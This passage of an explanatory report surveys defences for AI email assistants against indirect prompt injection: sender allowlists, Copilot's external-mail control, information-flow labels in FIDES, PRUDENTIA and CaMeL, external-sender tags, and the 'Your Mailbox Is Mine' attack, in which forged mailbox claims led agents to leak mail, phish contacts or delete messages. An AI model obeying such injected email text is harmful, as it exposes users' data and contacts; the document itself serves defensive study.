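Microsoft had planned something similar a year earlier. Ferreira (2025), in *Controls for XPIA risk from external emails in Copilot Chat*, reproduces Microsoft's roadmap entry 488798, created on 15 April 2025. XPIA stands for cross-prompt injection attack, Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection. Microsoft promised that administrators could control which emails Copilot summarised, giving "deterministic protection" against attacks from "unfamiliar domains". Deterministic here means that the same message always gets the same decision, unlike with a classifier that estimates whether a message is hostile. Users would also have seen which emails the policy excluded, and warnings on external mail. Microsoft planned a preview for May 2025 and a release in June.

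The entry appeared after Aim Labs privately reported EchoLeak and before the flaw became public. Microsoft may have planned the control in response, though the entry doesn't mention the flaw. The control may also be the setting against external email that Aim Labs mentioned on its question-and-answer page.

The term "unfamiliar domains" suggests a more flexible rule than the one Microsoft later built. A domain could be external and still familiar, as Benbow's is to Ruth's company. But the entry doesn't define the term, and Microsoft might have meant any domain outside the organisation.

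The version planned in 2025 most likely never reached general release in the form Microsoft had promised, although it could have been a setting outside Purview. An earlier version of Microsoft's documentation on DLP for Copilot lists rules for web searches, sensitive prompts and labelled files, but none for external senders. Microsoft also described the current control as a new feature when it announced it in May 2026. The absence of a roadmap entry doesn't show whether the 2025 version was released, because Microsoft removes entries when it releases, cancels or postpones a feature.

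The current control has its own roadmap number, 561552, and Microsoft has repeatedly delayed its general availability. In May 2026, Microsoft planned a preview for June and general availability for July. The public preview began on schedule, but by 17 July Microsoft had moved general availability to late January 2027. On 6 November it moved the start to early June 2027, about eleven months later than planned in May, with completion expected by the end of that month.

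Microsoft gave no reason in its November update. When the date was still January, Office 365 IT Pros called the long preview unusual and guessed that Microsoft wanted time to measure how well the control worked and fix its flaws. The problems with partner tenants and archive mailboxes fit that guess. For now, companies that use the preview are relying on a security control that Microsoft hasn't finished.

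### Allowlists for agents that act on mail

Copilot's control determines which messages the assistant may use when it answers a question. Other developers use sender rules to decide which messages may start an automatic task.

*The security model for AI agent email* (2026), an article from the business software company Zoho, recommends a sender allowlist for each workflow, meaning each automatic task that an agent performs. The mailbox can still receive and store messages from other senders, but those messages don't start the task. The article is general advice rather than documentation for a Zoho product.

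Separate lists let a company trust a sender for one purpose but not another. In Zoho's examples, an agent that handles financial approvals takes instructions only from listed internal addresses, while an agent that opens support tickets accepts mail from the domains of known customers. At Ruth's company, a message from Colin could start a payment approval, but an invoice from Benbow could not. Benbow's messages could still update the delivery schedule if its domain were on the list for that task.

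Zoho also separates the list of trusted senders from the list of actions an agent may take. An agent might have good reason to read a conversation but no reason to forward it outside the company. For payments and invoice approvals, Zoho wants a person to approve the action as well. That would let Ruth question an unusual request even when it came from a trusted sender.

The architect's enquiry is harder to fit into this scheme. A company can't list its future customers, so a workflow for new enquiries has to accept mail from strangers. Zoho's advice for support agents, to keep unknown senders from triggering sensitive actions, partly solves this problem. Ruth's assistant could add the architect's request to a list of enquiries but wait for her approval before sending a price.

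An allowlist that controls only what starts a task has a serious gap, because the agent can still find a stranger's message when it searches the mailbox. The message might trigger nothing when it arrives, but a week later Ruth asks the agent a question and the search retrieves the stranger's text, as in EchoLeak. To close the gap, the developer must also keep unlisted mail out of later searches or restrict what the agent can do after reading it. Some designs do this with an integrity label, a tag that records whether data came from a trusted source and carries over to anything derived from that data.

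Zoho argues that developers should build these trust decisions into the system instead of leaving them to the agent's reasoning. One reason is that attackers can hide instructions in the sender's display name, the message body, attachment metadata or earlier messages in a forwarded chain. A model might follow an instruction in the display name, but code that compares the sender's address with a list ignores it.

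### A personal agent with two sender rules

People who run their own agents can write their own sender rules. *Prompt Injection Defense* describes one such set-up, with different rules for email and chat.

The guide recommends using a small command-line program to check SPF, DKIM and DMARC before the agent acts on an email. This should catch the forged message from "Colin", but the owner would still need a list of trusted senders to tell Benbow from a fraudster whose own domain passes these checks.

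The check is also less reliable if the agent has to run the command itself, because the agent may have already read the hostile text, which could persuade it to skip the check.

The guide is stricter about direct messages in chat apps, where only senders on an allowlist can reach the agent. Its WhatsApp settings turn direct messages off and limit group chats to an approved list. The guide also describes a mode in which the agent accepts commands only from the owner's chat. This mode separates who may give the agent instructions from whose messages it may read. With it, Ruth could ask her assistant to summarise the architect's email without giving the architect any authority over the assistant, although hidden text in the email could still influence the model.

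The set-up has other protections besides sender checks. The agent must ask its owner before it sends or forwards mail, deletes messages, changes calendar events or creates mail filters. A filter removes suspicious words and characters from calendar titles and cuts the titles to 80 characters. According to the guide, attackers can disguise text to evade such a filter, so the set-up also limits which tools the agent can use. This reduces the damage an attack can do if it gets past the sender check.

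The table below compares these rules. It doesn't cover Gemini in Gmail, the mail connectors for ChatGPT and Claude, Apple Mail, the OpenClaw agent or services that give agents their own mailboxes. Any of these may also have sender rules.

| Product or set-up | Signal checked | Effect on senders who don't qualify | Default | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, external-email control (preview) | Sender's domain against the organisation's accepted domains | Copilot can't cite or summarise their mail, or use it for grounding | Off | Administrator |
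| Microsoft 365 Copilot, control planned in 2025 (outcome unclear) | "Unfamiliar domains", without a definition | Copilot would leave their mail out of summaries | Not stated | Administrator |
| Workflow allowlist recommended by Zoho | Address or domain on a list for each task | The mailbox stores their mail, but it starts no task | None, as this is advice | Whoever sets up the workflow |
| Email rule in *Prompt Injection Defense* | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | The agent should not act on their mail | The owner must add it | The agent's owner |
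| Direct-message rule in *Prompt Injection Defense* | Sender on an allowlist | Their messages don't reach the agent | The owner must add it | The agent's owner |

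## Should sender trust limit what the assistant reads or what it may do?

A gate can withhold an untrusted sender's message from the assistant, as Microsoft's external-email control does for Copilot. Or it can let the message through with an integrity label that marks it, and everything derived from it, as untrusted. Ordinary software then checks the label before the assistant sends or deletes anything or makes a payment.

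The case for labels is that the same text can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what influenced an AI agent, gives the example of a webpage that is safe to summarise but unsafe if an instruction in it determines who receives an email. Similarly, Ruth wants her assistant to tell her about the architect's enquiry, but she doesn't want the enquiry's text to determine where the company's price lists go. Excluding the message would protect the price lists, but it would also prevent the assistant from telling her about the enquiry.

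Excluding strangers' mail is simpler to build, and it also lets the assistant act without restriction, since it has read only trusted mail. An assistant that has read a stranger's mail may have to stop and ask.

### How labels combine

Computer scientists have studied this kind of labelling since the 1970s under the name information-flow control. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to AI agents. In their simplest scheme, each piece of data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The two labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a definite combination, known as their join and written ⊔:

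```
T ⊔ T = T
T ⊔ U = U
U ⊔ U = U
```

One untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted. If the assistant writes a paragraph from nine of Colin's messages and one from the architect, the paragraph is untrusted, even if nothing in it came from the architect. Costa and colleagues give a language model's output the combined label of everything the model read, because it is hard to tell which parts of its context the model relied on.

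A policy then determines what the assistant may do based on the labels. Under the trusted action policy, the assistant may take a consequential action, such as sending an email or making a payment, only if it decided to do so in a trusted context. Once it has read untrusted text, software blocks the action or asks the user to approve it. The assistant can still search and read without restriction.

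Costa and colleagues also describe labels that name people. Each label is the set of everyone who could have written the data, and joining two labels merges the sets. A summary of Colin's report and the architect's enquiry would carry the label {Colin, architect}, and a policy could check whether everyone in that set may request a payment. This version is the closest to a sender gate, but the experiments below used only the two labels T and U.

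### Summarising today's mail for a manager

Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to summarise today's mail and send the summary to her manager. Only message A, Colin's production report, and message C, the architect's enquiry, have arrived. The company's rule labels a message trusted if it comes from a known contact whose domain passed DMARC. The architect isn't a known contact, so message C is untrusted.

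A simple assistant that reads everything into one context would proceed like this:

1. Ruth's request enters the context, which is trusted.
2. The assistant reads Colin's report. T ⊔ T = T, so the context is still trusted.
3. It reads the architect's enquiry. T ⊔ U = U, so the context is now untrusted.
4. It writes the summary and tries to email it to the manager. The trusted action policy blocks the email or asks Ruth to approve it.

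The architect did nothing wrong, but the policy cannot distinguish this enquiry from one with a hidden command, so it treats both the same way. If the gate had excluded message C, the assistant would have sent the summary without any help from Ruth, but her manager would not have heard about the four staircases. Labelling the message instead keeps that information available, but the assistant can't then send the summary automatically.

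Labelling can quickly become disruptive in a busy inbox. Almost any summary of a day's mail will include something from a stranger, and every later action in that session then needs approval. A stranger could even interrupt the assistant's work on purpose by writing to Ruth.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The simple assistant got stuck because the model that chose its actions also read the architect's text. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed dividing these jobs between two models, a design known as the dual-LLM pattern. A planner chooses the actions without reading untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools and so can't send, delete or pay for anything.

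Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a version called FIDES. When FIDES fetches a message that would make the planner's context untrusted, it stores the text in a variable, a named container, and shows the planner only the name. It doesn't hide trusted text. Ruth's request would now run like this:

1. The planner fetches the mail. It sees Colin's report in full, but in place of the architect's text it sees a name such as `#mail-2.body#`.
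2. It asks the quarantined model to summarise the report and the contents of that variable.
3. FIDES labels the summary untrusted, because T ⊔ U = U, and stores it in another variable.
4. The planner calls the email tool with the manager's address and the name of the summary variable. FIDES fills in the text as the message goes out.

The decision to send an email and the choice of recipient both came from Ruth's request, so the planner's context is still trusted and the assistant can send the email. However, the strictest form of the trusted action policy would block the summary, because it requires every part of the call to be trusted, including the body. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues checked only whether the decision to use the tool was trusted.

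The architect could therefore influence the summary's content, but not who receives it. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email telling the quarantined model to write an empty summary. A cleverer attacker might get the model to add a false sentence, which Ruth's manager would read as part of a message from Ruth.

For some tasks, the planner needs the content of an untrusted message. If Ruth asks the assistant to put any meeting requests in her calendar, the next step depends on whether there are any. FIDES lets the planner open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted. A less drastic option is to have the quarantined model answer yes or no, and to permit further actions on the grounds that one word can't carry a hidden command. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, object that even a yes or no can push the planner into actions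 the attacker wants. Both points seem right, because a one-word answer can't introduce a new action but can trigger one already among the planner's options. Its safety therefore depends on what follows a "yes". A wrong answer about a meeting request might only add a false calendar entry, but a wrong answer about whether an invoice is due could cost the company money.

### What FIDES achieved in tests

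Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks for AI agents. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary user tasks and 36 attack goals. They paired each user task with every attack goal from the same environment and hid the attacker's instructions in data the agent would read. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and averaged the results over five runs.

The table below shows successful attacks across all four environments. It also shows tasks completed with no attack present in the office environment, which AgentDojo calls workspace. "Variable passing" hides all untrusted text and has no quarantined model to read it.

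| Design | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner | No | 152 | 75.0% |
| Basic planner | Yes | 0 | 37.0% |
| Variable passing | No | 0 | 47.5% |
| Variable passing | Yes | 0 | 48.0% |
| FIDES | No | 21 | 63.5% |
| FIDES | Yes | 0 | 59.0% |

Adding labels and checks alone to a basic planner stopped the attacks but also blocked about half of the useful work. This setup is the simple assistant from Ruth's example, which can no longer act after it reads a stranger's message. FIDES recovered much of the lost work by keeping untrusted text out of the planner's context. Hiding the text was not enough to make FIDES safe, because 21 attacks succeeded when the planner could open a variable and continue without a policy check.

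With checks on, FIDES completed 16 percentage points fewer workspace tasks than the unprotected planner. Most of that gap, 11.5 points, remained with checks off, partly because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, handled them better and completed 64.5% of tasks with checks on.

In banking, task completion fell from 98.8% for the unprotected planner to 52.5% for FIDES with checks, both using GPT-4o. Costa and colleagues explain that many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. Ruth's assistant would have the same problem if she asked it to make whatever payment is described in the latest invoice. A better model wouldn't fix this, because the task itself lets an outsider's document control a payment.

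The zeros in the table depend on how Costa and colleagues defined a successful attack. AgentDojo's scoring counted 160 successful attacks against the basic planner and three against FIDES with checks. After inspecting them by hand, the researchers excluded cases in which the policy had blocked the action, cases in which it deliberately permitted the action, and attacks that only changed the agent's wording, such as one that made it recommend a particular hotel. They say FIDES doesn't protect against attacks on wording, but a sender gate would if it kept the message out.

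### When sending or answering could leak data

Labels can also record who may read a piece of data, which helps when the assistant replies to outsiders. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article on using labels in its developer tools, describes a user, Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who isn't authorised to see the figures, has also written. Each email's label lists Alex and the sender as its permitted readers. Only Alex is on both lists, so the agent needs approval to send Marco a reply based on both emails.

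In this example, the sender's address helps determine who may see the data but doesn't affect whether the agent trusts the text. FIDES also uses an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it. Its policy lets the agent send an email if the recipients may already read everything in it, or if the planner decided in a trusted context to send it. The summary for Ruth's manager meets the second condition because Ruth asked for it.

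The other condition would let the assistant answer the architect after reading only the architect's email, since the reply would reveal nothing new. That is convenient for a simple acknowledgement, but it might also let a stranger talk the assistant into promising a discount, because such a promise doesn't have to contain confidential data.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses lists to control whom an agent may write to. The agent may always write to people on a trusted list and never to those on a blocked list, while messages to anyone else go through a content check. This middle category suits the architect, whom the company doesn't know but has no reason to block. Because these lists control outgoing mail, they can be used alongside a rule about whose mail the assistant reads.

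Labels protect only the actions that a policy covers. Costa and colleagues treat an answer to the user as harmless and check only tool calls, although they note that developers could check answers too. A policy limited to tool calls could have missed EchoLeak, where the data leaked through Copilot's answer. Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved sites as a public channel, so that the software checks them as it checks outgoing mail. For an assistant that mostly answers questions, excluding untrusted mail may be safer until its developers have identified every such channel.

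### Labelling by sender

FIDES can enforce a policy only as well as its labels describe the data. AgentDojo has no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues had to choose them. They note that mail servers can authenticate sender addresses using DMARC, which would be one basis for trusting some data, but they chose a simpler rule that treats a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo targets it. Some attacks target email bodies, so every email body is untrusted, whoever sent it.

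In the workspace tests, FIDES trusts no correspondent, so it treats a message from Colin like a message from a stranger. This provides a clear baseline but leaves sender-based labels untested. The 59.0% completion rate comes from these tests, and there is no matching figure for an assistant that trusts some correspondents.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of what sender labels might gain. If FIDES treated every message as trusted, it would hide and block much less and behave more like the basic planner, which completed 75.0% of workspace tasks. Trusting only some senders should put its completion rate between 59.0% and 75.0%. The real gain could be smaller, because calendar entries and files can also contain untrusted text.

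Authentication alone wouldn't determine the labels either, because a verified sender isn't necessarily trusted. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes that when AI agents send each other messages, the receiving system should label each message's content with its verified source, and the agent should check that label before a protected action. An email assistant could do the same with the result in the Authentication-Results header.

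One AgentDojo task shows why the sender matters. The user asks for a password reset link, and the mailbox contains more than one candidate. FIDES failed to return the right link because its planner couldn't distinguish trusted from untrusted senders. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) includes a run of a later system, PRUDENTIA, on a task with the same request. PRUDENTIA's planner saw two sender addresses, support@techservices.com and tech-services-password@aol.com, while both message bodies stayed hidden. It opened only the message from techservices.com and gave the user the link.

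The planner chose well, but it relied on a language model's judgment of which address looked more plausible, not on a sender gate. The published steps don't include an authentication check, so if an attacker had forged the techservices.com address, the planner would have had no other way to detect it.

### Endorsing a message or approving each action

Ruth will sometimes want the assistant to act on a stranger's message. She can approve each action, or endorse the message, which means deciding to treat it as trusted. PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, lets the planner request either from the user. It also gives the planner information about the labels and policies, so the planner can look for a plan that won't need permission.

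Kolluri and colleagues illustrate the difference with an email containing a ten-item to-do list in which each item requires a consequential action. If the user endorses the email, the agent can complete all ten after that one decision. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user must approve each action separately.

They measured how many AgentDojo tasks each system completed without human approval, and how many approvals it needed across the tasks it completed. The basic agent here asks for approval before every consequential action.

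| System and model | Completed without approval | Approvals across completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, GPT-5 | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| FIDES, GPT-5 | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA, GPT-5 | 72.7% | 7.3 |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 50.3% | 7.8 |
| PRUDENTIA, GPT-4o | 42.5% | 23.8 |

With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed more tasks alone and rarely interrupted the user. With GPT-4o, it did worse than FIDES on both measures, presumably because the weaker model planned badly around the policies. The extra planning also made PRUDENTIA more expensive, at about 3.9 US cents for an average workspace task with GPT-4o, compared with 1.7 cents for FIDES.

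Having few approvals is valuable if people make each decision carefully. Kolluri and colleagues assume that they do, and that a person would stop any action that came from an injected instruction. They also cite research on confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many security prompts begin to approve them without reading. Fewer prompts should help with that, but a mistaken endorsement does more damage. Suppose Ruth endorses an email after reading its ten visible items, and hidden text contains an eleventh. The assistant could carry out the eleventh without asking, whereas a prompt for that action might have alerted her.

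A sender gate is also a kind of endorsement. When Ruth puts Benbow's domain on an allowlist, she endorses every future message from Benbow. This saves her more prompts than PRUDENTIA could, but she decides with less information because the messages haven't been written yet.

Endorsing a single value is safer than endorsing a whole message. Seip and colleagues do this in SA-CUA, a system for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. One component works out what the value should be from trusted sources alone, such as the user's trusted contacts, without seeing the untrusted value. Ordinary code then compares the two values and endorses the untrusted one only if they match. No model reads the message during this check, so its text can't persuade a model to accept the value.

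Ruth's assistant could handle message B, the genuine invoice from Benbow, by comparing the account number on the invoice with the one in the company's supplier records. If they matched, the assistant could prepare the payment without trusting anything else in the email. The check works only for values the company already knows, so it couldn't confirm the architect's address for a first quotation.

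### CaMeL's source and reader tags

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, also divides the work between a planner and a quarantined model. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, who built an extension to CaMeL, describe the original system in *CaMeLoT* (2026). The planner reads the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task before it sees any mail. A separate interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model to extract information from untrusted text. A hostile email can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new step.

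A fixed program doesn't stop an attacker from changing the data that passes through it. Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to find the architect's address in the recent mail and send a brochure there. The program would correctly run one search and send one email, but a hostile message could supply the attacker's address. CaMeL therefore tags every value with Sources, which records where it came from, and Readers, which records who may see it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks these tags and allows or denies the call.

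A sender gate can distinguish Colin from a stranger only if the tag on a value records the verified sender as well as the fact that the value came from the mailbox. The policy could then accept a delivery address from Colin and reject one from anybody else. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension labels data by the kind of source, so anything an external tool returns, such as the messages in a chat channel, is untrusted regardless of who wrote it.

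Tags are also hard to track perfectly. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a leak in CaMeL that occurs when a program changes a value only if a secret condition is true. CaMeL updates the value's tag when the program makes the change but not when it skips it, so an unchanged value can reveal the secret while still tagged as public. They also report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of tasks it completed in AgentDojo's banking environment.

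Labels can disappear when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that if one CaMeL agent puts untrusted text into its request to another, the receiving agent treats that text as a trusted instruction from its user.

### Microsoft's claim about allowlists

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, as an experimental feature. A developer labels the data that each tool returns and marks the tools that must not run in an untrusted context. By default, the framework hides untrusted results from the main model and processes them with a quarantined model. If an action breaks a policy, the framework can block it or ask a person.

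Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced the feature, argues that most agents depend on a defensive prompt or a "hand-rolled allowlist". Microsoft says neither is deterministic and both "fail silently" when someone slips an override command into an email or other content. It doesn't specify what these allowlists contain, which could be senders, tools, websites or permitted commands, and it gives no test results for them.

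The claim is only partly right for a sender allowlist, which can fail silently when a trusted sender's message contains hostile text. Suppose the architect's enquiry and Benbow's invoice contained the same override command. A gate that admits only listed senders is deterministic and would exclude the enquiry every time. But it would admit the invoice without warning, because Benbow is on the list.

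Microsoft's own feature has a similar weakness. The framework treats a tool's results as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label them. An assistant with an unlabelled mail tool would treat every stranger's email as trusted, and the policy checks would not catch this. Microsoft acknowledges this default and has asked developers whether unlabelled data should be untrusted instead.

Microsoft has also tended to label data by where it is stored instead of by who wrote it. In its work with GitHub, a website where programmers share code, Microsoft treats files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. This resembles an internal-domain rule for email. Labeling by repository is easy, but it treats everyone who can write to a private repository as equally reliable.

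### The missing experiment

SA-CUA is the closest thing to a tested system for filtering what an assistant reads by sender. Its user sets up an allowlist of websites and email contacts, and the system shows its planner only the parts of the screen it has reason to trust. Seip and colleagues tried attacks that included a phishing email from a Gmail address resembling a real contact's. In one set of tests, no attack on SA-CUA succeeded, and it completed 86.2% of tasks, compared with 18.5% for a version of CaMeL for computer use.

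These results come from comparing complete systems that differ in many ways, so they don't show how much the contact list contributed. Seip and colleagues also assume that attackers haven't taken over the trusted sources. A limited search of research papers found no experiment that gave the same assistant the same mail and varied only which senders it trusted.

AgentDojo could support such an experiment if researchers added senders with different levels of trust. They could run FIDES with every email untrusted, then with known contacts trusted, and measure how many tasks are completed and how many attacks succeed. The attacks would have to come from strangers, forged addresses and the real accounts of trusted contacts. FIDES should still stop attacks from strangers, because their mail would carry the same label as before. An attacker writing from Benbow's account would be much more likely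 to succeed, because FIDES would not hide the message from the planner or restrict what the assistant did after reading it.

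## Does marking a message as external help people or models?

A company can also deliver an outsider's message, mark it "External" and let the reader decide how far to trust it. Many companies already do this for their employees. Ruth still gets all her mail, including the architect's enquiry, but the mark protects her only if it changes how she treats the message. The same is true for a language model that has the mark in its context.

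### How mail systems mark outside messages

A company can set a rule on its mail server that adds a prefix such as [EXTERNAL] to the subject line or a banner to the top of the message body. Microsoft's *Native external sender callouts on email in Outlook* (2021) lists complaints from customers who used such rules. Prefixes piled up as outsiders replied, and the changed subject line broke Outlook's grouping of messages into conversations. The added text also stays in the message when someone forwards it. If Ruth forwards the architect's enquiry to Colin, he receives an internal email marked as external.

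Microsoft therefore moved the mark out of the message. According to Office 365 for IT Pros (2021), Microsoft's mail server marks a message as external if it comes from a domain that the organisation hasn't registered. The server records this in a separate property of the message, and Outlook, where Ruth reads her mail, uses that property to show an "External" tag.

An administrator has to turn the tag on and can exempt up to 200 addresses or domains. According to Microsoft's reference page for this setting, *Set-ExternalInOutlook*, the exemption list uses the From address. If Ruth's company exempted Benbow, a stranger's message with a forged Benbow address could arrive without a tag if it got past the spam filter.

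Gmail has a similar label for work accounts. Google's *Email threads with recipients outside your organization will be labeled “External”* (2021) presented it mainly as a reminder to treat outside messages with caution and avoid accidentally sending confidential information to outsiders. Google turns these warnings on by default for organisations but doesn't offer them for personal accounts. It leaves them off for anyone in the organisation's directory or the user's contacts. Once Ruth had saved Benbow's address, Gmail would therefore mark the architect but not Benbow, while Outlook would mark both unless an administrator had exempted Benbow.

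### Hiding and imitating a mark

Most formatted email is written in HTML, the language of web pages, and includes style instructions that control the colour, size and visibility of the text. When a mail server inserts a banner into the message body, the sender's style instructions can apply to the banner too.

*Attackers Can Hide 'External Sender' Email Warnings With HTML And CSS* describes how the researcher Louis Dion-Marcil demonstrated an email that hid the warning. Another researcher, Jean Maes, pointed out that a sender could instead display a notice that the company had scanned the message and found it safe. Dion-Marcil didn't regard this as a bug in any particular email program. In *Exploring Anti-Phishing Measures in Microsoft 365*, the security firm Certitude hid a different Microsoft warning, which tells users that they don't often get email from an address. Both warnings could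 be hidden because they were in the message body. KnowBe4, which sells simulated phishing tests, tells customers how to hide their own banners during a test, but warns that some previews may still show them.

The tag that Outlook displays is harder to interfere with, because the sender's HTML controls only the body. A fraudster could put a picture of a reassuring label in the message, but it would appear in the body rather than where Outlook shows its tag. A subject prefix is also hard to remove, since the company's server adds it after the message is sent. But the sender writes the rest of the subject line and can claim there that the message is internal.

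### Do people respond to these marks?

Tests on people give mixed results for external marks and much better ones for explicit phishing warnings. *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions* (Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison. The researchers randomly divided 7,044 staff accounts at a German university hospital into 12 groups of 587. The hospital sent every account a simulated phishing email about a cafeteria voucher, with a link to a fake copy of the hospital's login page. One group saw no warning, and each of the others saw a different warning or faced some other obstacle, such as a disabled link.

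In the group without a warning, 16.5% of staff typed something into the login form and submitted it. The table shows how that rate changed with some of the marks.

| Mark on the phishing email | Login attempts compared with no mark |
|---|---|
| External tag in the subject line | 17% fewer, possibly by chance |
| External tag in the From field | 24% fewer, possibly by chance |
| External banner in the body | 53% fewer |
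| All three external marks together | 58% fewer |
| Plain-text phishing warning | 80% fewer |
| Phishing warning, with the sender's name replaced by "untrustworthy" | 94% fewer |

An external banner cut the rate to roughly 8%, a useful reduction, but a short tag had no reliable effect. Tolsdorf and colleagues suggest that staff had never learned what the tags meant, while the banner gave some context. Among administrative and IT staff, whose jobs most resemble Ruth's, more people tried to log in when the tag was in the subject line or the From field than when the message was unmarked. Each condition included only about 100 of these staff, so the difference may well be due to chance.

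An earlier simulation at the same hospital suggests another reason why the tags did so little. The emails varied in several ways, including whether the sender's address had an internal or external domain. The domain made almost no difference to how many people tried to log in. If staff don't treat an outside address as suspicious, a tag that points it out may not change what they do.

The hospital put its tags in the text of the message or its headers, so the experiment didn't test Outlook's built-in tag. *External email tags in phishing detection* (Laava, 2024), a Finnish thesis, describes an experiment that randomly assigned participants to receive simulated phishing with or without Microsoft's tag. It found no significant difference in how they handled the messages, but this result doesn't rule out a small benefit. Jon Coller reported a more favourable result in *Success Outcomes of Using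 External Sender Email Disclaimers* (2020), a discussion on a mailing list for security staff in education. He wrote that clicks on targeted phishing fell by 41% after his organisation introduced external warnings. He compared people during a gradual roll-out, which is weaker evidence than a published randomised trial, though the figure isn't far from the hospital's result for banners.

Warnings on mail that already looks suspicious have stronger support. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months. Employees who saw no warnings took the dangerous step requested in the email 2,994 times, compared with 998 and 893 times in the two groups that saw warnings. They also found that detailed warnings protected people no better than short ones. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018)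 found a smaller effect when it tested warnings about forged senders on people who thought the study was about something else. Tolsdorf and colleagues put the reduction in that study at about 10 percentage points.

An external mark appears on nearly all outside mail, most of it legitimate, while a phishing warning appears only when software has found something suspicious. If Ruth receives 50 outside messages each working day, she will see about 12,000 marks a year. When an attacker uses Benbow's hijacked account to send her new bank details, that message has the same mark as every genuine invoice from Benbow.

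People tend to stop noticing a warning they see often, which psychologists call habituation. Based on earlier research into visual warnings, Tolsdorf and colleagues expect this to weaken external tags in particular, because the tags appear whether or not anything is wrong. Their experiment tested each mark with a single email and didn't measure how people's responses change after they see the same mark on legitimate mail over time, so they regard their results as an upper limit on how well the marks work in daily use.

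### What happens when the reader is a model

Language models don't become habituated to marks in this sense, but most email assistants receive a message as text, which changes what each mark can do.

A model might read a banner that the sender had hidden from Ruth, because styling can make words invisible on a screen without deleting them. It would also read a subject prefix. It wouldn't see Outlook's tag unless the assistant's developer passed along the property behind it. The tag would then lose its main advantage, which is that it appears where the sender can't write. As with authentication headers, the model would read the genuine mark in the same context as any false claim in message D.

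Developers can try to make outside text stand out more by putting delimiters, such as a line of unusual symbols, before and after each email and telling the model that everything between them is data. An attacker may try to imitate the closing delimiter so that the rest of the email seems to come from someone else.

**Spotlighting**, a technique from 2024, changes outside text so that its origin is visible throughout. In one version, datamarking, software inserts a special character between the words of every email, and the developer instructs the model never to obey text containing that character. A fake closing line doesn't help the attacker, because the software marks that line too. Unlike an integrity label in FIDES, the marking works only if the model follows that instruction.

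Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by their source. They show it many examples in which retrieved text contains a command that conflicts with the user's request, and train it to follow the user. One such method, StruQ, puts instructions and data in separate parts of the model's input and trains the model to ignore any instructions in the data. Another, SecAlign, trains the model to prefer answers that ignore an injected command over answers that follow it.

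These methods usually rank types of source, such as the developer, the user and retrieved text. Every email counts as retrieved text, so Colin's report and a stranger's message get the same rank. A developer who wanted the model to give Colin more authority than the architect would also have to train it on sender labels and make sure that senders could not write those labels themselves.

Another limit applies even to a model that never follows instructions in an email. Ruth's assistant has to use facts from her mail to be of any help to her. If a stranger writes a false statement that makes a harmful action look necessary, the model can take that action while apparently still doing what Ruth asked.

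### Your Mailbox Is Mine

Wu and colleagues designed their attack to exploit this weakness. Older attacks mostly tell the model to ignore its task and do something else, so the injected command conflicts with the user's request. In the new attack, the email contains forged claims about the state of the mailbox and an explanation that makes the attacker's chosen action look like a necessary repair.

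The researchers tested it on agents built with four software frameworks and six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacks had four goals: stealing private mail, sending phishing emails to the victim's contacts, giving the user false information, and filling or deleting parts of the mailbox. For each goal and model, they ran five generated emails on each of the four frameworks, for a total of 480 trials.

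The attack succeeded in 353 trials, or 73.54%. Success rates ranged from 57.50% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85.00% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Four older attack templates, tested in the same setting, succeeded in 4.58% to 8.13% of trials. The next most successful attack, in which software repeatedly rewrote the email to improve it, succeeded in 33.13%. An assistant that resists the older templates may therefore still be easy to hijack.

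Wu and colleagues then removed parts of the attack to see which mattered. The success rate fell to 23.13% without the forged claims about the mailbox, and to 40.42% without the explanation linking those claims to the attacker's chosen action. The researchers also read the models' available reasoning in all 353 successful attacks. Each time, the model had treated the forged claim as true and used it to justify what it did next. This agrees with the results of removing the claims, though written reasoning isn't a perfect record of why a model acts. In 27 of the 127 failed attempts, the model questioned or ignored the claim, or didn't accept it as true.

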